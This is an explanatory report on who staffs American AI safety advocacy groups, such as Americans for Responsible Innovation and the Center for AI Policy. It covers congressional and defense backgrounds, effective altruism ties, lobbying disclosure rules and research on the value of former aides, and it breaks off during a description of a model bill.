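# Who staffs AI safety advocacy groups: former congressional aides, national security officials, lawyers, students and effective altruists

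## What advocacy groups need people for, and how their backgrounds can be known

AI safety advocacy groups are nonprofits that press legislators to regulate advanced artificial intelligence, mainly out of concern that future systems could cause catastrophic harm. They lobby, campaign or organize for particular laws, unlike research institutes. Most of the American groups formed after 2022. Their staff came from Congress, the armed forces and intelligence agencies, law, student activism, party politics and effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. The EA connection has since become a political issue. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes the Trump administration's attacks on the movement.

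Advocacy work starts with getting a meeting. In May and June 2023, an employee of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, held between 50 and 70 meetings with congressional aides. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue on the web forum LessWrong between the employee, who writes as Orpheus, and hath, describes these meetings. Orpheus had almost no policy experience and got most of the meetings by sending a short mass email to aides who handled technology. In the meetings, Orpheus introduced CAIS, talked about global security risks from advanced AI, sketched ideas for federal oversight and took questions. Some aides asked what a large language model was, while others asked about extinction, deepfakes, or how to regulate without losing to China. Many asked for draft legislation, which Orpheus didn't have.

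About one office in ten was considering introducing a bill or taking a central part in someone else's. Orpheus counted roughly four aides who cared a lot about extinction risk and could help a bill along, and thought that finding them was probably most of what the trip achieved. Orpheus was judging their own work and concedes that aides are polite to everybody, but the account suggests that a newcomer could get meetings fairly easily in mid-2023. Having something usable to leave behind was harder, and Orpheus later regretted not bringing bill text, a one-page summary and business cards.

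After the meetings, a group has to find a member of Congress willing to sponsor a bill, bring in allies and watch the wording. By November 2026 several groups were circulating their own texts. *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026) lists a bill from the Center for AI Policy, a draft from the campaign group ControlAI and a treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Some proposals described in the same post would have the government license independent organizations to evaluate AI systems. ethanelasky had heard people discuss requiring these evaluators to be for-profit, or to wait before hiring people who have left an AI company. Either rule might shut out existing evaluators such as the nonprofit METR. A group needs somebody who reads draft bills closely enough to notice such a clause and knows whom to call about it.

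Groups also try to reach legislators by getting their constituents to phone or write. That takes organizers, who don't need to know much about drafting bills.

AI safety advocacy groups all compete for attention with a much larger corporate effort. *Generative Influence*, a study by Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) for the consumer group Public Citizen, found that 3,570 people lobbied the federal government on AI issues in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists. Corporations and their trade groups were the clients in 82% of lobbyist-client pairings. The study counted lobbying on data centers and autonomous vehicles, so much of the activity had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Industry also recruits from the same places as the advocacy groups. Former senator Kyrsten Sinema and former representative Garret Graves chair the AI Infrastructure Coalition, a trade group for data center interests.

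### Inside a congressional office

Members of Congress run their offices as they like, but most offices have similar main jobs. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Staff* (2025) describes the usual duties, based on 1,377 job advertisements.

The chief of staff is the member's most senior adviser and manages the office. In the House, a chief may supervise up to 18 full-time people. Below the chief, a legislative director runs the policy team and briefs the member on legislation. Legislative assistants each cover between one and nine issues. They draft bills and amendments, write the member's memos and talking points, and meet advocacy groups. Legislative correspondents, usually in their first or second job, answer constituents' mail, so different staff often handle a lobbyist's briefing and a voter's letter on the same subject.

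Two specialized jobs in congressional offices are relevant to who gets hired to lobby. Military legislative assistants handle a member's work on committees such as Armed Services or Intelligence, and advertisements for the job often ask for military service or an active Top Secret clearance. Counsels, who mostly work in the Senate, generally need a law degree. A retired officer or a lawyer who lobbies on AI may well be meeting someone with a similar background.

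*The US AI policy landscape*, a careers guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that congressional committee staff usually have more direct influence over policy than staff in a member's personal office, because committees rewrite bills and decide whether they go forward. The guide also offers two rules of thumb: Senate offices matter more than House offices, and the majority party's staff matter more than the minority's. Standalone bills rarely pass. Most policy changes are included in bills Congress has to pass anyway, such as the annual defense authorization act, and an outsider who does not know this can spend a year working on the wrong bill.

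Aides largely decide what a member hears about a subject like AI. The legislative assistant takes the meeting, chooses what goes into the memo and writes the talking points. An aide with nine issues cannot study each of them. Orpheus met people with about a hundred priorities who had found no time to learn about AI and were glad of anyone who could explain it. Aides this busy tend to rely on people they already trust, so a Hill veteran (a former member of Congress, or someone who has worked for a member or a committee) is worth money to an advocacy group. According to the careers guide, reputation and relationships often count for more than a job title in Congress more generally. Aides rarely switch parties, so a former Democratic aide's contacts may be of limited use in a Republican office.

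### How the field grew

Think tanks and fellowships came first. By 2023, researchers at several policy institutes were working on risks from advanced AI, and programs such as the Horizon fellowship were placing specialists in congressional offices. Much of the money came from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. By then, Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million to prevent harms from future AI models, according to Matsakis (2023) in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*.

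CAIS and the Center for AI Policy registered their first federal lobbyists in the second half of 2023, during a wider surge in AI lobbying after the release of ChatGPT. By Tanglis and O'Grady's count, the number of people lobbying on AI issues was flat from 2020 to 2022, then rose by about two thirds in one year.

By 2025 campaign groups were recruiting volunteers and members of the public, and by October 2026 AI safety money was going into elections, as Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races*. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, put the total for AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million as of November 6, three days after the midterms. (A super PAC may spend without limit on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them.) Of that, $44.4 million came from committees that Gage classes as AI safety or AI populist, and $27.9 million from the technology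 industry's side. Little of this money seems to have reached the volunteers. Gates (2026), in the survey *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, argues that grassroots groups remain badly short of money, though Gates founded one of them and the groups wrote most of the survey's entries themselves.

### Effective altruism, its main funder and the tax code

Effective altruism grew in the 2010s around Oxford and Silicon Valley. Its followers first focused on global poverty, infectious disease and animal welfare. Part of the movement later prioritized humanity's long-term future, and so the possibility of a catastrophe caused by AI. The movement's reputation suffered in 2022, when prosecutors charged one of its largest donors, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, with fraud. Since then, some people have played down their connection to it.

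Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, reports having directed more than $4 billion since 2014 (Coefficient Giving 2025). It has worked closely with Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Good Ventures has no staff, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, and the couple co-founded the grantmaker that advises them. Other donors have recently joined, but The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that their contributions, a little over $300 million in two years, went mostly to global health. The Chronicle also lists AI safety and the effective altruism community among the causes that the $4 billion supported. A grant for AI policy work is therefore easy to mistake for evidence that the recipient is an effective altruist.

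Tax law also affects hiring. US nonprofits in this field are mostly 501(c)(3) or 501(c)(4) organizations. A 501(c)(3) is a charity and may do some lobbying, as long as it isn't a substantial part of its activities. Asking a congressional aide to support a bill counts as lobbying, as does urging the public to contact a legislator about one, but explaining to an aide how AI models work counts as education. A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organization, may make lobbying its primary activity and do some election work if that stays secondary. A group that wants both kinds of status can set up two linked organizations. The researchers may then appear on one organization's website and the lobbyists in the other's filings, so anyone looking into the staff has to check both.

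### Tracing where staff came from

The evidence on staff backgrounds comes from the groups' team pages, federal lobbying filings, and biographies published elsewhere, such as in conference programs, university pages and news profiles.

Lobbying filings are the most formal source on staff backgrounds. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) defines a lobbyist as someone who is paid by a client, makes more than one lobbying contact, and spends at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying over any three-month period. A group with lobbyists on staff must register once it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. It must also list certain government posts, called "covered positions," that each of its lobbyists held in the previous 20 years.

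Covered positions include much more of Congress than of the rest of government. Any job with a member or a committee qualifies, down to the most junior correspondent. The definition also includes people "functioning in the capacity of an employee", which arguably covers a congressional fellow paid by an outside organization. In the executive branch, it covers White House staff, the top ranks of political appointees, confidential or policy-making aides known as Schedule C employees, and military officers from the grade of brigadier general upward. It leaves out colonels, career intelligence analysts and most of the Senior Executive Service, the government's top career managers. A researcher using only filings would therefore find nearly all the former congressional staff but miss many of the former national security officials, whose government service is usually found in a biography.

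The filings are also unreliable in places. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, estimated in *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) that about 22% of quarterly reports may have failed to disclose covered positions properly, with a margin of error of up to nine percentage points. That figure is for all federal lobbying, and nothing suggests that AI safety groups do better or worse. A blank on a filing is therefore weak evidence that someone never held a covered position, though a listed position is good evidence that they did.

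Consultants are harder to identify. A group's federal lobbying filing names only its own employees, while lobbyists from an outside firm appear on the firm's filing. An adviser who plans strategy but never contacts an official is on neither. The federal definition of lobbying also doesn't cover efforts to persuade state legislatures or the public, so the public record on groups that mainly do such work is largely what they choose to publish.

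Advocacy groups publish selective information about their staff. Their team pages list current staff, and groups usually remove people who leave, although archived copies and old filings can fill some of the gaps. Groups also write these pages to impress, so a post with a Senate committee will be near the top, while a student club from ten years ago may be left out. This probably makes staff look more like Washington professionals and less like movement people than they are.

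Many people belong in more than one category, so adding up the categories would overstate the number of staff. For example, a lawyer who worked for a Senate committee and ran an effective altruism group at college would be counted three times.

A person has an EA tie if there is documentation that they took part in the movement, worked for an EA organization, or work for a group that takes money from an EA funder. News coverage often doesn't distinguish between these ties. Matsakis's article describes most of Washington's new AI think tanks as "linked" to effective altruism, but the links vary considerably. Eric Gastfriend, who co-founded Americans for Responsible Innovation, had participated in the movement by co-founding an EA student group at Harvard, but said in 2023 that he was paying for the new organization himself. CAIS had a grant from Open Philanthropy, which is a funder tie but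 is not evidence of what its lobbyist thought. A former employee of Rethink Priorities, a think tank with EA links, would have an employer tie even if they had only wanted a research job.

Funding is the weakest of the three as evidence about a person. Open Philanthropy also gave money to the Center for a New American Security, an established defense think tank, but that does not make the defense analysts there effective altruists. Participation is stronger evidence, but its date matters. Daniel Colson, founder of the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, helped run a project in his twenties to start EA groups at every college, according to a 2016 speaker biography. By 2023 he was trying to distance himself from the movement, so the biography does not establish what he believes now. Someone may also share the movement's outlook without ever having said so in public, and then the most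 anyone can report is that no documented tie has turned up.

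## Americans for Responsible Innovation: a former congressman and former congressional aides

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is a Washington advocacy group with nearly 40 staff. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Eric Gastfriend, who had run a health technology company, started it in late 2023 and announced it in March 2024.

Carson represented eastern Oklahoma for two terms and left the House after losing a Senate race in 2004. Roll Call's *Brad Carson's latest role puts him in the fight over AI* reports that he went on to run the Cherokee Nation's businesses, earn a Bronze Star for weapons intelligence work with the Navy in Iraq, and teach at the University of Virginia. He also served as under secretary of the Army and acting under secretary of defense. He co-founded ARI while he was president of the University of Tulsa and moved to the group full time in May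 2025.

Gastfriend's entry on ARI's website mentions only his company, DynamiCare Health, and its awards from federal health agencies, and leaves out his effective altruism student group. In their launch statement, *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation* (2024), he and Carson said that individuals, not industry, would fund ARI.

### Who works there

In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Team* page listed 36 people, not counting outside advisers. On a quick reading, about eight had worked in Congress, as members or staff, four had defense or military backgrounds and three came from AI safety research organizations. Those numbers depend on what counts as a background, so the recount here uses fixed definitions. Congress covers anyone listed as having held a House seat or worked for a member or committee, but work for a state legislature doesn't count. Defense covers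 the armed forces, the Defense Department and the service academies. AI safety research covers research or research management at an organization mainly concerned with catastrophic risk. Anyone who fits two categories counts in both.

The recount also gives eight, four and three, though two people are borderline. Michael Lee, a research analyst, is in the defense group only because he graduated from the Air Force Academy. The rule leaves out Sheriff Almakki, a former State Department officer, because he did his safety work, testing AI models for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, as a consultant for the companies that made them. Carson counts twice, so the three categories cover 14 people. Of the other 22, seven had worked or trained in civilian federal agencies such as the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau, and 15 came from universities, think tanks, nonprofits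 and private firms.

The eight Hill veterans were:

| Name | Job at ARI | Earlier work in Congress | Party of the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brad Carson | President | House member from Oklahoma | Democratic |
| Doug Calidas | Senior vice president, government affairs | Chief of staff to Sen. Amy Klobuchar; chief counsel to Sen. Joe Manchin | Democratic |
| Mitch Kominsky | Vice president, government affairs | Technology counsel to Sen. John Barrasso; House oversight committee | Republican (Barrasso) |
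| Chris MacKenzie | Vice president, communications | Communications director to Reps. Kendra Horn and Terri Sewell; aide to Rep. John Delaney | Democratic |
| Blair Mallin | Chief of staff | Director of operations to Klobuchar; scheduler to Rep. Steve Israel | Democratic |
| Scott Weathers | Associate director, government affairs | Policy adviser to Rep. Diana DeGette; legislative assistant to Reps. Julia Brownley and Matt Cartwright | Democratic |
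| Sarah Kessel | Manager, government affairs | Senate energy committee staff | Not listed |
| Aaron Dorshow | Policy analyst | House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party | Not listed |

People who had worked in Congress made up 22% of the staff but held four of the five government affairs jobs, the ones that involve lobbying. The fifth went to Annika Olson, a former legislative representative for the air traffic controllers' union. ARI therefore looks like a fairly ordinary policy organization whose lobbying team came mostly from Congress.

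The mix of staff backgrounds changed quickly. By October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Team* page listed 38 people. By the same rule, seven came from Congress, seven from defense and one from AI safety research. Weathers had left, as had two of the three former safety researchers. The new defense people included a retired Navy commander and a former deputy director at the Air Force Research Laboratory, who was a non-resident fellow. Three of the seven defense people had worked for the same small Pentagon office, the National Security Innovation Network, which suggests some hiring runs through former colleagues.

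ARI had two in-house lobbyists, Calidas and Satya Thallam, according to federal filings from early 2024 collected in ProPublica's *Lobbying by Americans for Responsible Innovation*. Thallam had been chief economist of the Senate homeland security committee and had also worked at the White House budget office. He was ARI's senior vice president of government affairs, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Satya Thallam* page, but neither of the 2026 team pages lists him.

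A separate filing in ProPublica's database lists six outside lobbyists. Patrick Hayes had been Manchin's chief of staff, MJ Kenny had worked for the Senate Democratic whip, and Leslie Zelenko had been legislative director to Rep. Mark Pocan, a Democrat. Two others came from Republican offices. David Peluso had been chief of staff to Rep. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who then chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Adam Hechavarria had been legislative director to Sen. Todd Young, one of the four senators who led the Senate's AI working group. Lisa Kountoupes had been the White House's liaison to the House. ARI's founders had few senior Republican contacts, and the lobbyists gave the group some within weeks of its launch.

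### What a former aide is worth

A former aide brings contacts. Calidas held four jobs under Klobuchar and two under Manchin, and had been a fellow and investigator at the Senate Finance Committee. Someone with that history knows which aide handles a subject and can usually get a reply.

Former aides also know procedure, such as which committee will get a bill and when its text can no longer be changed. They have a sense of what an office can accept, because a chief of staff spends years judging which positions a member can defend to constituents and when the member needs a cosponsor from the other party. Orpheus, a newcomer in 2023, got meetings without this knowledge but had no bill text to offer.

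Carson told Roll Call that members of Congress are "overwhelmed by the sheer number of issues". He said congressional staff are a very important audience for his work, partly because they understand how to use large language models, and misuse them.

Economists have tried to measure how much of a lobbyist's value comes from contacts and how much from knowledge, which is difficult because a good former aide has both. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) looked at what happened to the revenue of lobbyists who had been Senate aides when their former bosses left office. These lobbyists knew as much about policy and procedure as before but had lost a contact, so a sudden fall in revenue should reflect that loss. Their revenue fell by 24%, and by more when the senator had been more senior or had held more powerful committee posts.

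The same economists explained the method in a 2011 review article, *The Power of K Street*, using an earlier version of the study. They estimated that a typical lobbyist's practice lost about $177,000 a year after the senator left, and found that the loss lasted at least three years. Revenue dropped abruptly rather than gradually when the senator left. This counts against another explanation they considered, that weaker aides work for senators whose careers are already fading, so the lobbyist's revenue might have been falling anyway.

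Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) compared contacts and expertise more directly in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, using records on about 37,000 federal lobbyists active between 1999 and 2008. They treated a lobbyist's campaign donation to a politician as a sign of a connection. They classed a lobbyist as a specialist if at least a quarter of their work, measured in dollars, was on the same issue in every year they were active.

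When politicians moved to new committees, the lobbyists connected to them tended to start working on those committees' subjects. A lobbyist hired only for knowledge of health policy would have little reason to switch to defense because one legislator did. Bertrand and colleagues also compared the prices of lobbying contracts reported in outside firms' filings. Having a relevant specialist on the team added about 3 to 5% to the price, while having someone with a relevant connection added 8 to 10%, or roughly $5,000 to $6,300 on an average filing. White House experience added still more.

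Expertise helped lobbyists reach the other party. About 17% of the non-specialists connected to a politician belonged to the opposite party, and the share among specialists was about nine percentage points higher. Legislators seem more willing to listen to lobbyists from the other party who know the subject, which is encouraging for a group whose lobbyists mostly come from one party. Still, specialists from the opposite party made up only 7.6% of a politician's connected lobbyists.

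An aide's contacts also include other aides. In *Cashing In On Connections*, McCrain estimated that congressional experience can bring a lobbyist hundreds of thousands of additional dollars, depending on whom they know. *Revolving Door Lobbyists and the Value of Congressional Staff Connections* (2018) attributes most of this extra value to ties with former coworkers. Coworkers often move to other offices, so these ties may outlast the member's career. However, the losses that Blanes i Vidal and colleagues measured suggest that ties to coworkers do not fully replace a former boss who is still in office.

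ARI's contacts appear to vary in value. Manchin left the Senate in January 2025, and Horn, Delaney and Israel had left the House years earlier. Klobuchar, Sewell and Barrasso were still in Congress in 2026. Barrasso had become the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, so Kominsky, the only one of the eight with a listed Republican employer, may have had the team's most useful contact.

These studies measure what clients pay, though, and clients can overpay. Neither shows that connected lobbyists change more votes. The studies also cover lobbying in general. Most aides know less about AI than about taxes or farm policy, so knowledge might matter more in AI lobbying. Bertrand and colleagues give some reason to doubt that. When Congress became busy with an issue, they found no rise in specialists' earnings, because non-specialists started lobbying on it too.

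### Limits on lobbying after government

Federal law makes some former officials wait before using their contacts. According to the House Ethics Committee's *Negotiations for Future Employment and Restrictions on Post-Employment for House Staff* (2024), the rule for senior aides covers anyone who earned at a rate of $130,500 or more, 75% of a member's salary, for at least 60 days in their last year. For one year after leaving, they may not contact the offices that employed them that year on someone else's behalf. Former House members may not try to influence anyone in either chamber for a year, according to the committee's *Negotiations for Future Employment and Restrictions on Post-Employment for House Members* (2024). Former senators must wait two years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Post-Employment, “Revolving Door,” Laws for Federal Personnel*.

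The Senate is stricter with its aides. Those above the pay threshold may not contact any Senate office for a year, and the Senate Ethics Committee's *Post-Employment Restrictions Quick Reference* (2020) bars other personal office staff from lobbying their former office for the same period.

The rules are fairly easy to avoid. In *Sorting for K Street*, Wirsching examined records on all full-time congressional staff from 2001 to 2016. After Congress tightened enforcement in 2007, aides' salaries clustered just below the threshold at which the lobbying ban applies. Aides who moved below it became about two percentage points more likely to go straight into lobbying, against an average rate of 1.5% a year. One senior aide told Wirsching about a colleague who had turned down a raise to avoid the ban.

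Other former officials help with lobbying without registering as lobbyists. *Shadow Lobbyists* (d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2023) estimates that a lobbying firm's revenue rises by 10 to 20% when a former congressional official joins without registering.

None of these bans restrains Carson, who left the House in January 2005.

### A broad agenda and letters from the states

ARI works on more than catastrophic risk. In its launch statement, it named current harms, such as algorithmic bias and election interference; national security, including export controls; and "emerging risks" that could grow as AI improves. Carson told Roll Call that these subjects are connected. Discrimination, harm to children and students' dependence on chatbots weaken democracy and people's ability to think clearly about the future, he said, and weakened institutions will find it harder to deal with "misaligned"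 AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers didn't intend.

The argument is plausible, but Carson offers little evidence that reducing chatbot harms to teenagers, for example, would leave Congress better able to handle a loss of control over AI. As a former congressman, he would know that a broad agenda also helps lobbyists, because it gives them something to discuss with members who care about children or China but have never thought about extinction. The launch statement came before many of the current staff arrived, so the founders probably set the agenda first and hired to match it. Dorshow, for example, had been an export control analyst at a law firm, and Rachel Hovde had advised the Commerce Department's export control bureau.

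ARI used its knowledge of Congress to fight federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into their budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill. More than 260 state legislators signed a letter against the ban that June. The press release *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* names a Republican from South Carolina and a Democrat from South Dakota as the lead signers. It lists ARI among the organizers, along with Common Sense, which works on children and media, and the youth-led group Encode. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

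That November, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise tried to put preemption into the annual defense bill. ARI released another letter the week after the news broke. Its press release, MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*, lists 176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent, from 43 states. That adds up to 280, not 290, and MLex's *280 US state lawmakers say Congress shouldn't preempt their AI laws* (2025) also gives 280.

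In 2026 ARI organized a third letter, against the draft Great American AI Act, which would have blocked state laws on the development of certain AI models for three years. StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal* reports that 51 of the people who signed in June 2025 also signed this letter.

A Republican member of Congress can easily use a letter like this to oppose party leaders by pointing to Republican legislators back home. Because the letter presents the dispute as one about states' rights, the member needn't take any view on AI risk. A group needs somebody who knows Congress to see that, and a standing list of state legislators to get signatures in a week. The letters' effect is harder to judge. StateScoop notes that state officials, privacy advocates and attorneys general also fought the 2025 ban, and the 99 to 1 vote was too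 lopsided for one group's letter to have decided it.

Carson does not reject preemption outright, which leaves him room to bargain over a federal bill. He told CNBC that if Washington produced a comprehensive federal approach, preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order" (*What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections*, 2026).

### Public First Action and its super PACs

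In 2025 Carson also founded Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. Stewart had resigned from the House in September 2023, so his one-year lobbying ban was over. The group works with three political committees. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, and Public First PAC supports both, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Each founder leads the committee for his own party, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*, an entry in a database of political spending.

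The two men set out to counterbalance the technology industry's super PACs, especially Leading the Future, whose donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. They first hoped to raise $50 million and had announced $80 million by the end of June 2026. Carson told Roll Call that they would back candidates who want "reasonable guardrails" on AI and oppose selling America's best chips to China. Many Republicans could oppose those sales without agreeing to much regulation.

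In February 2026, Public First Action's Democratic committee backed Alex Bores with $450,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress, had helped write the state's AI safety law. The same month, Public First Action announced ads for Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, according to Capital Brief's *Anthropic donates USD20m to US political group backing AI regulation*. Blackburn had led the Senate amendment that removed the ten-year ban on state AI laws.

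By early July the group had spent $20 million and backed candidates in 11 races. Bores lost his primary after Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. CNBC found that all the group's other candidates had won. Nearly all of Leading the Future's candidates had won too, which suggests that both sides mostly picked likely winners.

Former members of Congress are more useful here than aides because they have asked voters and donors for support themselves. Candidates can treat a call from Carson or Stewart, whichever is in their party, as a call from a colleague. Stewart also lets Republican donors and candidates deal with a fellow Republican rather than a Democrat from a group backed by effective altruist money.

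### How bipartisan is it?

Critics can reply that the bipartisan arrangement is mostly a front for Democrats and EA-linked donors. ARI's staff list gives some support to the claim about Democrats. Of the eight Hill veterans on staff in August 2026, five had worked for Democrats or been one, and one had a listed Republican employer. By October, ARI had hired a former regional press secretary for the Democratic National Committee, and Tim Ryan, a former Democratic congressman, is an adviser. ARI also has people with conservative connections, including a scheduler from the Heritage Foundation and an adviser from the Foundation for American Innovation, but few of them lobby.

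This was a disadvantage in 2025 and 2026, when Republicans controlled Congress and the White House. Bertrand and colleagues found that lobbyists associated with a party earn more when that party is in power, so most of ARI's in-house contacts were with the party whose connections were worth less. The outside lobbyists and Stewart partly made up for this.

The group's results look more bipartisan than its staff. Republicans hold more than half of the country's state legislative seats but were 37% of the signers of the November 2025 letter. Still, 103 Republicans publicly opposed their own leaders in Congress by signing it, many more than the group would need just to appear bipartisan.

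Critics are right that ARI has a financial link to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy's *Americans for Responsible Innovation general support* page records a grant of $3 million over two years from its program on risks from advanced AI. That would hardly pay 36 people, so ARI must have other income or further grants from Open Philanthropy. Roll Call mentions funders associated with the founders of eBay and Facebook. Gastfriend has also participated in effective altruism, but the published biographies of Calidas, Kominsky and most of their colleagues show no tie to it beyond their employer's funding.

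It's difficult to tell whether the money shapes what ARI asks for. Much of its agenda, including algorithmic bias and children's safety, has supporters with no connection to effective altruism. But a funder worried mainly about catastrophe would also want to protect state AI laws, and might fund a broad coalition to do so. The fight over preemption would therefore be expected whether or not the money influences ARI.

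Public First Action, whose largest known donor is the AI company Anthropic, is harder to defend on this point. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026, saying that there were "few organized efforts" to mobilize people who understood the stakes. ARI's promise to take no industry money doesn't cover Public First Action, but the same man leads both organizations. ARI's best-documented funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and Curi adds that it has close ties to many AI executives, especially at Anthropic.

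Citation Needed describes the super PAC network as funded mainly by Anthropic and cites critics who think the company is promoting rules that would benefit it. By June, Anthropic's gift was a quarter of the announced total. A spokesman told CNBC that Anthropic had restricted the gift to educating the public about AI policy, but that can still free other money for elections. Carson says employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X have donated too.

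Outsiders can't check most of this because Public First Action does not disclose its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* points out that super PACs normally have to name their funders, but passing the money through a 501(c)(4) hides the original donors. When the article appeared, Public First Action was the only AI-related 501(c)(4) it discussed that was funding super PACs.

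## The Center for AI Policy: experienced lobbyists who lost their funders

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) had a much smaller staff than ARI and asked Congress for much stricter rules. It was a 501(c)(4) that focused on catastrophic risk. Four volunteers launched it in June 2023, and it closed two years later because its donors stopped funding it.

Jason Green-Lowe, the lawyer who later ran the group, said in a public appeal for donations in May 2025 that none of the volunteers had any political experience. But Thomas Larsen, executive director in the group's first months, told a federal advisory committee in October 2023 that the team had experience in AI safety research, communications, policy and law (Larsen 2023, *NAIAC Public Comment*). CAIP may have begun hiring by then, or Larsen may have been describing a very new organization as favorably as he could.

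Legis1, a site that summarizes lobbying disclosures, dates CAIP's first filing to December 2023. ProPublica lists a registration, a third-quarter report and a termination, so the group may have first registered some months earlier. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, the CAIS Action Fund, also filed for the first time in 2023. A press article reposted by the forum user Espiritdescali lists both groups among many organizations that had just started lobbying on AI, including Andreessen Horowitz, the NAACP and the AFL-CIO.

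Other coverage was less friendly. Green-Lowe recalled reporters treating AI safety advocacy as a "naive or corrupt pet project" of billionaires, and thought CAIP had changed this by getting to know the reporters. Someone who reviewed a former colleague's account of the group thought the change came about because critical reporters turned their attention to industry once it was clear that industry had more influence.

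### Who ran it

Green-Lowe graduated from Harvard Law School in 2010 and worked for small firms that represented people who had been injured, fired or evicted. He later advised homeless shelters on federal rules. CAIP hired him as legislative director, but much of the founding team quit soon after the first professional hires in the winter of 2023, and he ended up running the group. Until October 2024 he also wrote all its grant applications.

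His two main lobbyists came from opposite parties. Brian Waldrip had worked in the House for more than 16 years, including as legislative director to John Mica, a Florida Republican, and on the staff of the transportation committee, where he worked on autonomous vehicles. Kate Forscey had been senior technology adviser to Anna Eshoo, a Democrat who represented part of Silicon Valley, and had also worked for a wireless industry association and for Public Knowledge, which campaigns on internet policy.

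Green-Lowe said everyone on the government relations team had at least ten years of experience on Capitol Hill. That seems generous to the third member, Mark Reddish, who had handled government affairs for an association of emergency call centers and first responders but whose biography lists no job in Congress. Waldrip and Forscey were Hill veterans, but Mica had left the House in 2017 and Eshoo left in January 2025. The research on lobbyists' contacts suggests that these departures made the two lobbyists' contacts less valuable.

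Green-Lowe had the clearest personal tie to effective altruism. He wrote that he had been an effective altruist for 15 years, and a rationalist, part of an overlapping community that discusses reasoning and AI risk on sites such as LessWrong. A government relations specialist who commented on his appeal had met him at an effective altruism conference in 2024.

The biographies of Waldrip, Forscey and Reddish show no such tie. The three were connected at most through a funder, because CAIP took money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker closer to the rationalists than to Open Philanthropy. Two junior colleagues had done research or other work for the Center for AI Safety, which is a tie through an employer only if that organization counts as part of the movement.

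Green-Lowe thought that the people who already cared about AI safety, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, rarely knew how to lobby. So he hired experienced advocates as well and had each group teach the other.

### Meetings, money and a model bill

CAIP lobbied only through its own staff, at a cost of roughly half a million dollars. Legis1 lists $483,720 in lobbying costs through March 2025, including $77,591 in the first quarter of that year. A later Legis1 page adds $74,165 for the second quarter but gives a total of $531,720 since 2024, which fits the earlier total if CAIP spent about $26,000 in 2023. These figures may not be exact, because the earlier page also links Forscey to filings worth more than the group's entire total. At the early 2025 rate, lobbying took about a fifth of CAIP's $1.6 million annual budget.

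By May 2025, CAIP had held 20 events and 406 meetings with congressional offices. Green-Lowe wrote that the group met most of the people responsible for AI policy in both chambers about once a quarter. But 406 meetings in two years is only about 50 a quarter, so he must have meant a fairly small set of aides. Orpheus, a newcomer, had held at least that many in two months, so the number of meetings is weak evidence of what Waldrip and Forscey added.

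The seniority of the people CAIP met is better evidence. Green-Lowe said CAIP often had repeat meetings with legislative directors and committee counsels, some of whom called to ask for advice. Three offices accepted CAIP's changes to draft bills, such as giving a safety office more power or protecting its officials' financial independence, but none of the bills passed. Green-Lowe wouldn't name the offices because that would break Washington's norms.

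Other results were public. CAIP endorsed about a dozen bills, and three sponsors quoted it in their press releases. It was the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have spent $5 million on ways for synthetic DNA sellers to check their customers. Representative Bill Foster spent half an hour at a February 2025 event where students from 14 universities demonstrated AI risks to aides. Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican whom CAIP had endorsed, wrote to AI executives about their security promises in language that Green-Lowe thought resembled CAIP's candidate survey.

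Congressional offices also asked CAIP whom it represented and what other groups thought of its proposals. Its staff's experience in Congress didn't give CAIP a constituency, so it also employed an organizer, who was building a network of student groups at 25 colleges.

CAIP's most ambitious work was its model bill, the Responsible AI Act. The group's *Model Legislation* page describes the bill as a template for legislators worried about risks that could kill millions of people. It would in effect create a licensing system. Developers of the most advanced models would have to pay for private audits, and a new federal office could block a model's release if it found the audit inadequate.

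The bill had several other parts:

- **Liability:** Companies that jointly caused a catastrophe would share responsibility for it, and private groups could sue over damage of at least $1 billion.
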